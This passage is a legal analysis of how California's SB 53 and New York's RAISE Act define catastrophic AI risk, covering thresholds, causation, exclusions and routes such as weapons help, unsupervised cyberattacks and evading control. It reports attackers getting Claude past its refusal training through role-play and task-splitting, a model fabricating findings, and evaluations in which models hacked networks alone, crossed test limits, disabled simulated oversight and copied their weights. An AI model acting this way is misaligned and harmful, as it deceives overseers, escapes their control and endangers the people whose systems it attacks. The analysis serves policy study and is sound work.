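By that logic, SB 53 should have a fairly low threshold too, since meeting it mostly obliges a developer to assess a risk and write about it. But legislators set its dollar figure at double the one in SB 1047, a bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

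Some laws avoid a fixed number by letting an official decide. A catastrophe insurance bill in the New York State Legislature would have covered, among other events, any natural disaster that the governor designated as a major catastrophe. This avoids drawing a line between 50 deaths and 51, but the designation comes only after the event, so an AI developer deciding whether to release a model couldn't know what would qualify.

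### Whether 50 and $1 billion are the right numbers

There is no official explanation for either figure. The committee's two analyses of SB 53 don't give one, and neither do the findings in the two statutes.

The casualty and dollar thresholds are roughly consistent with each other. Treating 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion implies $20 million per person. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024 when it weighed the costs and benefits of safety rules. The July draft's threshold of 100 people implied $10 million. Nobody on record made this calculation, and SB 53 gives a serious injury the same weight as a death, so the match may be a coincidence.

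LawAI argues that the threshold is too high. It points out that an employee apparently couldn't report a risk of 49 deaths as a catastrophic risk, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. It calls the threshold "unprecedented" in this kind of law and expects it to discourage people from speaking up, because the harm from a new AI capability is hard to estimate. An AI-assisted attack on the scale of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, would fall well short of the casualty threshold.

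This argument is most convincing in the case of whistleblowers. An employee who overestimates a risk may lose their job and then have to convince a court that they had "reasonable cause" to expect more than 50 casualties, while a company that makes the same mistake writes an unnecessary assessment. California also protects people who report suspected violations of the law, whatever the size of the danger, but that may not help an employee whose company has a dangerous model and still fully obeys SB 53.

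Other critics thought the bar was too low. A reader commenting on the *guide to sb 1047*, posted on the forum LessWrong, worried that California could use that bill to regulate things unrelated to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. The same complaint applies to SB 53, since a billion-dollar theft, which criminals have already carried out, is far less severe than the end of humanity.

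Unlike a gang of thieves, a model that can steal $1.2 billion without supervision can be reused the next day against a different exchange. The size of one theft is therefore evidence of what the model can do, so a threshold far below extinction can still be useful. Wiener never presented extinction as the minimum. Asked in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* why he had concentrated on the worst harms, he answered that his bill was about "one specific category of risk".

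Any fixed number is arbitrary, and both groups could fairly complain about that too. But 40 or 75 would have worked about as well for the definition's main purpose, which is to sort risks for planning. The definition is rarely needed to measure damage afterwards. The committee introduced it under the heading "Scoping", to answer the question of which risks are "especially concerning". A developer testing whether its model can help make a nerve agent will produce a forecast too vague to distinguish 49 deaths from 51, perhaps that a successful attack could kill anywhere from ten people to several thousand. Such a risk can qualify even if the most likely toll is below 50.

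That answers the objection to the numbers, except where someone has to apply them to past harm, as the incident-reporting rules may require. It doesn't answer the objection to the single-incident rule. A developer might correctly foresee that its model will enable $20 billion of fraud in thefts of $20 million each, and the rule would still exclude all of it. The definition would also exclude foreseeable disruption that leaves property intact. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the narrow approach partly because the law's reports should give policymakers the information they need to improve the rules. But companies don't have to report on a type of harm that the definition excludes, so policymakers may learn little about the gaps they need to fix.

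The single-incident rule does prevent unrelated crimes from adding up to a catastrophe. Hundreds of millions of people use the most popular models, and over a year some of them will use one to commit crimes. If every loss counted towards the same total, almost any popular model could eventually pass $1 billion. SB 1047 offered a compromise, which the blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, summarised as $500 million in damages "from related incidents". Under a rule like that, the sixty frauds would count together if one agent or one flaw connected them, but sixty strangers' unrelated crimes would not. Legislators would have to define "related", which is also difficult, but a company could no longer leave a billion-dollar fraud campaign out of its risk assessment just because the agent defrauded each victim separately.

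## How much the AI must contribute, and which harms are excluded

A risk can be large enough to meet the definition and still fall outside it if the harm is too remote or the model would contribute too little to it. Both laws cover only a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model will "materially contribute" to the casualties or losses. "Foreseeable and material" concerns how likely the harm is, while "materially contribute" concerns the model's share in causing it. The text of SB 53 in AGORA gives no probability for either.

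People often merge the two ideas. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described catastrophic risks as ones that "could foreseeably and materially contribute to a mass casualty incident". Goodwin writes that the use of a model "could cause" the harm, which omits the idea that the model might only contribute to it.

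But a harm can meet one condition and fail the other. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so someone planning a mass killing will probably ask one to correct the spelling in a manifesto. That is foreseeable, but the corrections would contribute almost nothing to the deaths. Conversely, a model might contribute decisively to a disaster too far-fetched for any sensible developer to plan for.

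### How likely the harm must be

"Foreseeable" has a fairly broad meaning in California injury law. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone and Telegraph* (1983), a drunk driver hit a man in a phone booth beside a busy road, and the companies responsible for the booth argued that they couldn't have foreseen it. The California Supreme Court let the case go to a jury. It held that a harm can be foreseeable even if it isn't more likely than not, as long as it is "likely enough in the setting of modern life" that a thoughtful person would take it into account. Another car had hit a booth in the same spot less than two years earlier, which helped the man's case.

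By that standard, a developer couldn't dismiss a disaster just because it is unlikely. Declining to test for a danger also wouldn't make it unforeseeable, since the question is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen.

For "material", the closest comparison is securities law, which also deals with what companies must disclose. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered when uncertain merger talks were important enough to matter to shareholders. It said to weigh the probability of the event together with its magnitude. The case doesn't settle what "material" means in SB 53, but a court would probably start from ideas like these.

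Suppose a developer expects one serious attempt at a biological attack every ten years, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success with the help of its model. On average, one attack would succeed every 200 years. A business could ignore those odds for a small loss, but they are hard to call immaterial when thousands of people might die.

Under this reasoning, a large enough disaster can make almost any probability look material. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people amounts to a thousand expected deaths. If that were enough, developers would have to write up every far-fetched disaster scenario. The word "foreseeable" has to set the limit by requiring some evidence that the harm could happen, such as a test result, a near miss or a believable chain of steps.

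A developer must describe in its frontier AI framework how it sets thresholds for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, so it has to look for warning signs before it knows whether the risk is material.

### How much the model must contribute

"Contribute" is a weaker word than "cause" or "enable". SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act both used "caused or materially enabled", which suggests that the harm would have been difficult or impossible without the model. A model can contribute to a harm that a determined person might have managed to cause without it, so on this point SB 53 is broader than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

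Under California's standard instructions for injury cases, jurors decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. The phrase "materially contributed" is best known from a British case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker had inhaled silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault only for the smaller one. The House of Lords still held the employer liable because it treated any contribution too large to ignore as material.

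A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the choice of test. A harmful project succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 1.2% of the time with model A, and 5% of the time with model B.

| Measure | Model A (1% to 1.2%) | Model B (1% to 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | 2 | 40 |
| Chance of success multiplied by | 1.2 | 5 |
| Share of successes that needed the model | About 17% | 80% |
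| Extra expected deaths per attempt, if a success kills 1,000 people | 2 | 40 |

Model B's contribution is material on any reasonable view, because four out of five successful attempts would have failed without it. Model A's contribution is harder to judge. On remand in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law said that statistics alone could show that a drug had probably caused a child's birth defect only if the drug more than doubled the risk. Model A increases the risk by far less than that. But it probably meets the standard in *Bonnington*, because one success in six is too many to ignore.

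The lower bar suits SB 53 better. The doubling rule helps courts decide liability for past injuries, while SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess future dangers and disclose their findings. The instruction to read SB 53 liberally also supports the lower bar. Still, a developer could reasonably argue that "materially" must exclude something, such as a rise of 0.2 percentage points.

In practice, nobody could measure model A's contribution directly. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 1% success rate from a 1.2% one would take about 43,000 attempts with the model and another 43,000 without it. Telling 1% from 5% would take fewer than 300 of each, still far more than anyone will run for a complete weapons project. Developers therefore have to infer the contribution from tests of individual steps and expert judgement.

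This gives some force to an objection from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. Its letter to legislators, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), called the focus on material contribution "overly broad", warned that it "may be indeterminable", and complained that the definitions gave developers no measurable threshold. Legislators later narrowed other parts of the definition but kept the material contribution wording. A numerical threshold would have looked clearer, but companies would have had to report precise estimates they had no means of making.

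### Compared with what

The table assumes a 1% baseline, but someone has to choose that baseline. Suppose the project succeeds 1% of the time with a search engine, 4% of the time with existing chatbots, and 5% of the time with a new model. The new model multiplies the chance of success by five compared with the search engine, but by only 1.25 compared with existing chatbots.

If each developer compared its model only with the latest competing one, the danger could grow greatly without any company reporting a material contribution. Nine consecutive releases that each raised the chance of success by a fifth would take that chance from 1% to more than 5%.

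A developer has an argument for using competing models as the baseline, since it would be odd to hold a company responsible for help that anyone could get elsewhere. Under California's jury instructions, conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, and a criminal whom one chatbot refuses may turn to another.

The history of SB 53 suggests the opposite. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the Chamber of Commerce coalition had urged legislators to adopt the working group's marginal-risk standard. That standard's baseline is older technology, such as search engines. Availability from another foundation model also doesn't count toward the exclusion for public information. Neither point expressly sets the baseline for "materially contribute", but together they suggest comparing a model's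 contribution with what was possible before foundation models. That comparison is also more useful for a law meant to help the state track how dangerous AI is becoming.

### Information that is already public

Both laws exclude risks from information that a model outputs if the public can get it in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, such as a chemistry textbook, because the model then adds little. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 lacked this exclusion, and the Chamber of Commerce coalition asked for it.

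The older version of this exclusion, in the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, covered only information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". A comment on the LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* pointed out that a developer could still be liable for harm involving public information that an ordinary person couldn't get. SB 53 has no such limit, so a paper in a specialist archive might now count as public. But SB 53 is stricter about the source, which can't be another foundation model.

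The best argument for the exclusion is that developers would otherwise have to treat ordinary science as a hazard. Chatbots might refuse to help chemistry students with material already available in books, without making anyone safer.

The best argument against excluding publicly available information is that the hard part of making a weapon is often putting the information together. Every step might be public but scattered across forty papers, some of them wrong, until a model combines them for a beginner. The exclusion mostly avoids this problem because it requires the information to be public in a "substantially similar form", and forty scattered papers don't much resemble one working set of instructions. But the developer is the first to judge whether the two are similar, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that they are.

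Such claims can be checked by comparing the model with a search engine. A model that merely repeats public information should barely improve on what someone could do with a search engine alone. If tests of weapons assistance show success rising from 1% to 5%, the model is probably doing more than repeating what is public. The exclusion applies only to information. If a model breaks into a power company by itself using a published technique, the developer can't rely on the technique being public, because the model's actions caused the harm.

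### Lawful federal activity

SB 53 excludes risks from any "lawful activity of the federal government", such as a military cyberattack that uses a frontier model. Legislators added this exemption after the coalition asked for it. Neither SB 1047's list of exclusions nor the first RAISE Act had one. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, a provision that the New York State Senate's final bill lacks.

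Without the exclusion for lawful federal activity, a company that supplied the Pentagon might have to describe military capabilities in summaries for a state emergency office. A lawful strike that killed more than 50 enemy soldiers could also count as a catastrophe. States have little power to regulate federal operations, so California and New York gave up less authority than it might seem.

The exclusion doesn't distinguish the intended effects of federal activity from unintended ones. If a federal agency lawfully ran a model to defend its networks, and the model escaped and shut down a hospital system, a developer could argue that the risk came from lawful federal activity. The better reading is that the risk came from the model evading control, which was not part of the government's activity, but the text doesn't settle this. An exclusion limited to the intended effects of federal operations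 would have protected military secrets almost as well.

The exclusion covers only "lawful" federal activity, so a developer would in theory have to consider whether its government customer might break the law. The developer may not know what the customer is doing, especially if the work is classified. The exclusion doesn't cover state police or foreign governments. It also appears in California's whistleblower chapter, so it may limit what an employee can report as a catastrophic risk from a government project.

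### Harm in combination with other software

The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". For example, a criminal gang might use a chatbot to translate the menus of a working ransomware program. The coalition had asked for this exclusion too, and SB 1047 had contained a similar one.

This exclusion seems to add little to the main definition, which already requires that the developer's activities would materially contribute to the harm. But courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant, and the two provisions differ slightly. The main definition covers contributions from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, whereas the exclusion depends on what the model itself contributed. The exclusion could therefore matter if a company's deployment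 somehow helped an attacker but its model contributed almost nothing.

The main argument for keeping this exclusion is that it reassures developers. Businesses build models into thousands of products, and developers have good reason to want the law to say explicitly that a model's trivial role in someone else's software doesn't count.

The main worry is that it encourages everyone involved to blame everyone else. An attack might use five models and a dozen ordinary programs, and each maker could call its own part minor. California courts have faced a similar problem in asbestos cases, where a worker may have breathed fibres from many companies' products. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the state's Supreme Court allowed a worker to win by showing that one company's product was a substantial factor in adding to his risk of cancer. He didn't have to prove whose fibres had started the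 tumour. The court excluded contributions that were only "infinitesimal" or "theoretical". If judges took the same approach to SB 53, a developer wouldn't be excused just because many others had also contributed.

In September, the trade groups made a much more valuable request, asking that the bill make clear that a developer's obligations stop once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model. They didn't get this change, and SB 53 even defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" and for "combination with other software". If a company publishes its model's weights and a stranger removes the safeguards, the company's deployment may still have contributed materially to any resulting harm. Whether this counts as a catastrophic risk depends on how foreseeable the change was, and such changes are usually very foreseeable when the weights are published.

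### New York's rule on intervening humans

New York's legislators originally set a separate test for cases in which a person misuses a model. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" counted as the result of a developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

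The "probable consequence" condition may have been easier to meet than it sounds, because it applied to the person's conduct rather than to the success of the attack. Few users will ever try to make a nerve agent, but among hundreds of millions of them, it may well be probable that somebody will.

The condition about prevention was the more important limit. If no reasonable safeguard could have stopped the misuse, the harm didn't count, however many people it killed. This is a poor way to define a danger, though it might be a fair way to assign blame, because officials most need to hear about the risks that nobody knows how to prevent. The bill also banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because of the condition, a developer could have argued that the ban didn't apply to a model whose misuse was impossible to prevent, even though the developer could have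 prevented the harm by not releasing the model.

For harm inflicted by another person, New York's bill required both that the person's conduct was foreseeable and that the harm could reasonably have been prevented or reduced. The industry's main complaint about the bill was therefore overstated. The trade group CCIA (2025) told Governor Hochul that the bill would make developers responsible for other people's uses of their tools "even when developers have no control over those uses".

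The chapter amendment replaced the rule with California's wording. A risk that depends on human misuse now has to meet the same tests as any other, whether or not the developer could have prevented it. Developers lost a defence, but the amendment also removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes.

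New York's law kept a related provision stating that nothing in the law prevents a large developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. SB 53 has no matching clause. The difference probably matters little to enforcement, because the penalties are for failures such as not publishing a document or not following a framework, and those failures aren't excused if a hacker caused the harm.

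It could matter more if victims sue under ordinary injury law, where developers in both states can try to shift the blame to whoever misused the model. A separate California law, AB 316, limits one version of that argument. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

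## The listed routes to catastrophe: weapons, cyberattack, crime and loss of control

A large, foreseeable harm caused mostly by a model counts as catastrophic under SB 53 or the RAISE Act only if it also comes by one of the three routes listed in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025): expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or evading control. If a bridge collapsed and killed 200 people because its engineers had trusted a chatbot's faulty arithmetic, the collapse would not meet the definition.

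The routes differ most in the role people play. With a weapon, someone asks the model for help. In a cyberattack or theft, the model acts without human supervision. In a loss of control, the model evades the people trying to supervise it.

### Expert-level help with a weapon

The weapons route covers "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, even if the person getting the help has complete control of the model throughout. It does not cover other weapons. Expert help with a truck bomb like the one used in Oklahoma City in 1995 would fall outside this route, although that bomb killed 168 people, more than three times as many as the size test requires.

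Neither law defines "expert-level". It could mean that the model's answers are as good as a specialist's, or that a beginner with the model can do what only a specialist could do before. The first reading fits the statute better, because the separate requirement of a material contribution already covers the effect of the help. But the committee that explained the list stressed that a frontier model can guide someone through making a pathogen, which sounds more like the second reading.

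The choice matters because the two readings can lead to different conclusions about models from the same period. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues tested virologists and AI models on difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. The virologists averaged 22%, even though their questions matched their specialities and they could use the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. By that measure, AI was already giving expert-level help with parts of virology in early 2025.

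Hong and colleagues measured the effect of such help in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory that together resemble producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

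The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. So few people finished that a trial would need roughly 350 participants in each group to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate, from 6% to 12%. The trial also can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist who lacks one skill. The models it used are about a year and a half old, so it probably understates what current ones can do.

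The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices trying to make such weapons. SB 53 calls for similar caution because it covers foreseeable risks as well as proven ones.

### Cyberattacks and crimes with nobody in charge

A cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, qualifies under this route only if it happens "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Most naturally read, this means that any one of these kinds of human involvement, if meaningful, is enough to exclude the conduct from this route.

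The July 2025 draft had no such condition for cyberattacks. It also covered a model that could merely "assist" in one, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Neither law defines "cyberattack". Military writers often reserve the word for operations that disrupt or destroy, and treat spying separately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses a broader definition that includes stealing controlled information. This broader definition probably fits SB 53 better, because the size test counts loss of property as well as damage to it.

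Among the listed crimes, murder requires malice and theft requires an intent to steal, and it is far from clear that a model can have either in the legal sense. The statute largely avoids this problem by covering conduct that would be one of these crimes if a human had committed it. If an agent invents a fake investment fund and takes the deposits, one can ask whether a jury would convict a person who did the same, without deciding what the agent intended.

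That approach leaves out most accidents. Suppose a model running a chemical plant unsupervised ignores obvious warnings and releases a gas that kills 60 people. A human operator that careless might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, which isn't on the list. Arson isn't either, so if an unsupervised model used robots to burn down $2 billion worth of empty warehouses, the fire would have to qualify in some other way. SB 1047 would have covered both cases more easily because it included Penal Code crimes that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

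New York copied this list from California, although the two states' criminal laws differ. In California, assault is an attempt to injure someone, while in New York it generally requires an actual injury. New York's penal law also calls most theft "larceny". These differences probably won't matter much, because the size test requires serious injuries or large losses anyway.

### A hacking campaign that people directed

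The human oversight condition is easiest to test on a real attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one the company detected in mid-September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. A group that Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

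The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security critics doubted that figure.

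People still made the important decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the human spent five to twenty minutes on it.

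Anthropic's report contains evidence both for and against calling the human involvement in the attack "meaningful". It refers to "minimal human oversight" and describes the attack as largely executed "without human intervention at scale". But one of its headings ends "with human supervision", and it describes human intervention "at strategic junctures" and human oversight at "strategic decision gates". The statute also uses the nouns "oversight", "intervention" and "supervision".

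The attackers' involvement was probably meaningful. Someone who can stop an attack before each serious step is supervising it, even if each approval takes only a few minutes. Checking Claude's results also seems like supervision, and the attackers had to do it because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work.

A court could avoid this conclusion by looking at each stretch of work separately. Nobody was directing the model during the hours between approvals, and the statute requires only an incident "involving" a model that acts unsupervised. But under that reading, the oversight condition would exclude very little. A court could also hold that "meaningful" oversight must protect the public, which a criminal's supervision does not do. That reading fits the law's purpose better than its history, because legislators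 removed the word "assist", which would have covered human-directed attacks directly.

The espionage campaign would probably have failed the size test anyway, because Anthropic reported no deaths and a company usually still has its data after a spy copies it. But a similar group could use the same methods to steal $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. If a person spent ten minutes approving that theft, that involvement would probably keep it from qualifying on this route, although it could have under the July draft.

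This is a bad place to draw the line, since the victims lose just as much either way. A definition that covered assistance wouldn't include every hack in which someone had consulted a chatbot, because the material contribution requirement already excludes trivial help. Legislators arguably had reason to treat AI tools for finding weaknesses more gently than help with nerve agents, since those tools help defenders as well as attackers. But that supports lighter rules on hacking tools in general, and it doesn't explain why a brief human approval should make the difference.

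The gap is smaller than it looks for the strongest models, because the definition covers foreseeable risks. If a model can carry out an attack alone, its developer can foresee that someone will let it, even if most criminals would rather supervise. The gap matters most for a model that makes a skilled hacker much more dangerous but can't complete an attack without one.

### What the strongest models can do without help

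By December 2026, the strongest models could complete a cyberattack without a human, at least on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results from its hardest cyber range, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack on the simulated computer systems of a made-up company that does sensitive commercial research.

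The institute built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no planted way in. The institute tested three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
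|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior the AI Security Institute hadn't seen in its cyber ranges before. Progress had been very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute concluded then that Mythos could at least attack small, vulnerable business systems once it had access to them.

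The Zero Energy results are directly relevant to the oversight condition because the models worked without human help. An unsupervised cyberattack on a fairly well-secured network is therefore now technically possible. Twelve successes in a row rule out a fluke, but they don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would manage such a streak about one time in 20.

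The results show much less about whether a model could cause a loss of more than $1 billion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network or responding, so the test couldn't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. The institute had also switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies to the public versions.

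Some of these differences made the test harder, because a small network offers an attacker fewer ways in and the models had no internet access. The institute describes its results as a lower bound.

Breaking into a network also isn't enough to cause a billion-dollar loss. The model would have to find something worth that much on one network, or spread to many victims in what a court would treat as a single incident. It would then have to steal or destroy property, since lost business may not count. Few companies hold $1 billion in a form that software can steal over a weekend, though the Bybit theft shows that some do. A simulated cryptocurrency exchange with defenders on duty would test the dollar threshold much better than a simulated research company.

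The low cost suggests that many smaller attacks could add up to a very large loss. At $168 a run, attacking a thousand companies would cost about $168,000 in model usage. If one attempt in ten succeeded and each success cost the victim $15 million, the losses would total $1.5 billion. Under the single-incident rule, they would probably count as 100 separate losses, each far too small to qualify as catastrophic.

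Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found a similar improvement when it tested whether models could find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, up from 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the "Elite" category.

Real attackers are mostly using AI for more ordinary work. In November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were adapting AI-driven software made for testing defences, and the agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Whether attacks like these could fit the definition depends partly on how closely the attackers supervise their tools.

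### What counts as evading control

A human-directed attack might still qualify if the model was evading its developer's control. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful work, and the spies used role-play to get around that training, but it is more natural to say that they evaded Anthropic's control than that Claude did. If tricking a model counted as evasion by the model, nearly every misuse would qualify, and the oversight condition for cyberattacks would be almost pointless.

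If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer doesn't control the copy, but the model didn't evade that control. A company that publishes the weights voluntarily gives up most of its control, so the main control left for the model to evade is the user's.

Neither law specifies whether a model must intend to escape. The word "evading" suggests that it must, since people don't usually evade things by accident. A lawyer could also argue that "evading" means something narrower than "loss of control", a phrase used in the incident list. But SB 53's findings attribute catastrophic risks to malfunctions as well as malicious uses, which suggests a broader meaning. One of its critical safety incidents also requires "deceptive techniques", so legislators knew how to require deception explicitly.

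*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A model taking a hacking test should attack, but only within the limits of the test. If it crosses those limits because it pursues the task too broadly, it has gone beyond its developer's control, even if it wasn't trying to escape. Whether it has also evaded control depends on whether that phrase requires an intent to escape or only the crossing of a boundary.

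The boundary reading is more useful because evaluators can observe whether a model did something unauthorised, but nobody can reliably establish its intentions. In September, for example, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software other people rely on. The institute could measure how often they occurred without knowing what the model was trying to achieve.

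The laws also don't say how long a model must be out of control, and there is little reason to require a minimum. In 2012, faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. That software was far simpler than a frontier model, but the loss shows how quickly an automated system can do damage. A model that cut the power to a city's hospitals and ignored orders to stop should count as having evaded control, even if engineers regained control within the hour.

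### How other definitions of loss of control compare

A bigger disagreement is over whether people can regain control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This definition excludes the hospital example if the engineers can simply switch the model off. It also excludes a model that escapes its developer but obeys a criminal, because someone still controls it.

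They focus on what they call active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people gradually lose control by relying on AI for so many important decisions. SB 53's word "evading" fits only the active kind, because the passive kind can happen even when a model does exactly what people ask.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes loss of control more broadly, as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" means that control could count as lost while humans still have some of it, and the model doesn't have to escape.

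*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) grades events by severity and persistence rather than setting a single cut-off. The mildest grade is deviation, followed by bounded loss of control, which is serious but not permanent, and strict loss of control, which is permanent. The scheme lets developers describe a small failure without treating it as the end of human control.

| Definition | Whose control matters | Must control be hard to regain? | Is large harm required? |
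|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer's or user's | Not stated | Yes, through the size test |
| Bengio and colleagues | Anyone's | Yes | Not stated in the definition |
| EU code of practice | Humans' | No | Not stated in the definition |
| Stix and colleagues | Humans' | Depends on the grade | Depends on the grade |

Suppose an agent defies its user and steals $1.2 billion, and engineers shut it down two days later. A foreseeable risk of this would probably count as catastrophic under SB 53, but Bengio and colleagues wouldn't call the event a loss of control. Now suppose a model copies itself to servers that nobody can find and does nothing harmful for a year. Bengio and colleagues would probably call that a loss of control, but it would matter under SB 53 only if someone could foresee it causing enough harm.

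Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but weren't yet capable of causing a loss of control. In laboratory tests, models had disabled simulated oversight, and one had copied what it was told were its own weights to new servers. One reason for their judgment was that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. Since then, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy has lasted almost two days. Difficulty with long tasks is therefore a much weaker reason to think AI systems can't cause a loss of control, though the result doesn't show that a model could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

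### Why behaviour counts only when joined to harm

SB 53's definition covers both what a model does (the routes) and how much harm results (the size test). Requiring both keeps the definition from becoming far too broad. A coding agent that ignores its user and deletes a folder has arguably evaded control, but the harm is too small to call a catastrophe. A train crash that kills 100 passengers is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, but an AI company shouldn't have to assess that risk just because the railway uses a chatbot to write its timetables.

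Requiring both a listed route and a large enough harm works fairly well for weapons and cyberattacks, where a developer can often estimate the harm a successful attack would cause. It works less well for models that evade control. An escaped model might do nothing or might do enormous damage, and it is hard to tell which from the escape alone. The developer still has to connect the escape to a large enough harm before the risk counts.

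Because the definition concerns risk, behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone can still help make that connection. The attacks on Zero Energy harmed nobody, but a developer that knows the results can hardly call an unsupervised cyberattack unforeseeable. Similarly, if a model repeatedly evaded its monitors in testing, a damaging escape would be easier to foresee.

The developer would also have to consider where the model runs, because testing the model alone can't show whether its behaviour poses a catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues write that the danger depends on the importance of the systems the model works with, the resources it can reach and the actions it has permission to take. The same evasive behaviour might be a nuisance in a customer service chatbot but could kill people if the model managed a power grid.

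The harm must arise from an incident "involving" a model that does one of the listed things, but the text doesn't say that the listed conduct must directly cause that harm. Suppose a model evades control inside a cloud company, and engineers cut the power to a data centre to stop it. The shutdown disables emergency call systems, and 60 people die. A foreseeable risk of such an event could qualify even though the model never touched those systems, so a developer may have to plan for the dangers of stopping a model as well as those of letting it run.

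## Which incidents must be reported: the law and the 2026 Hugging Face hack

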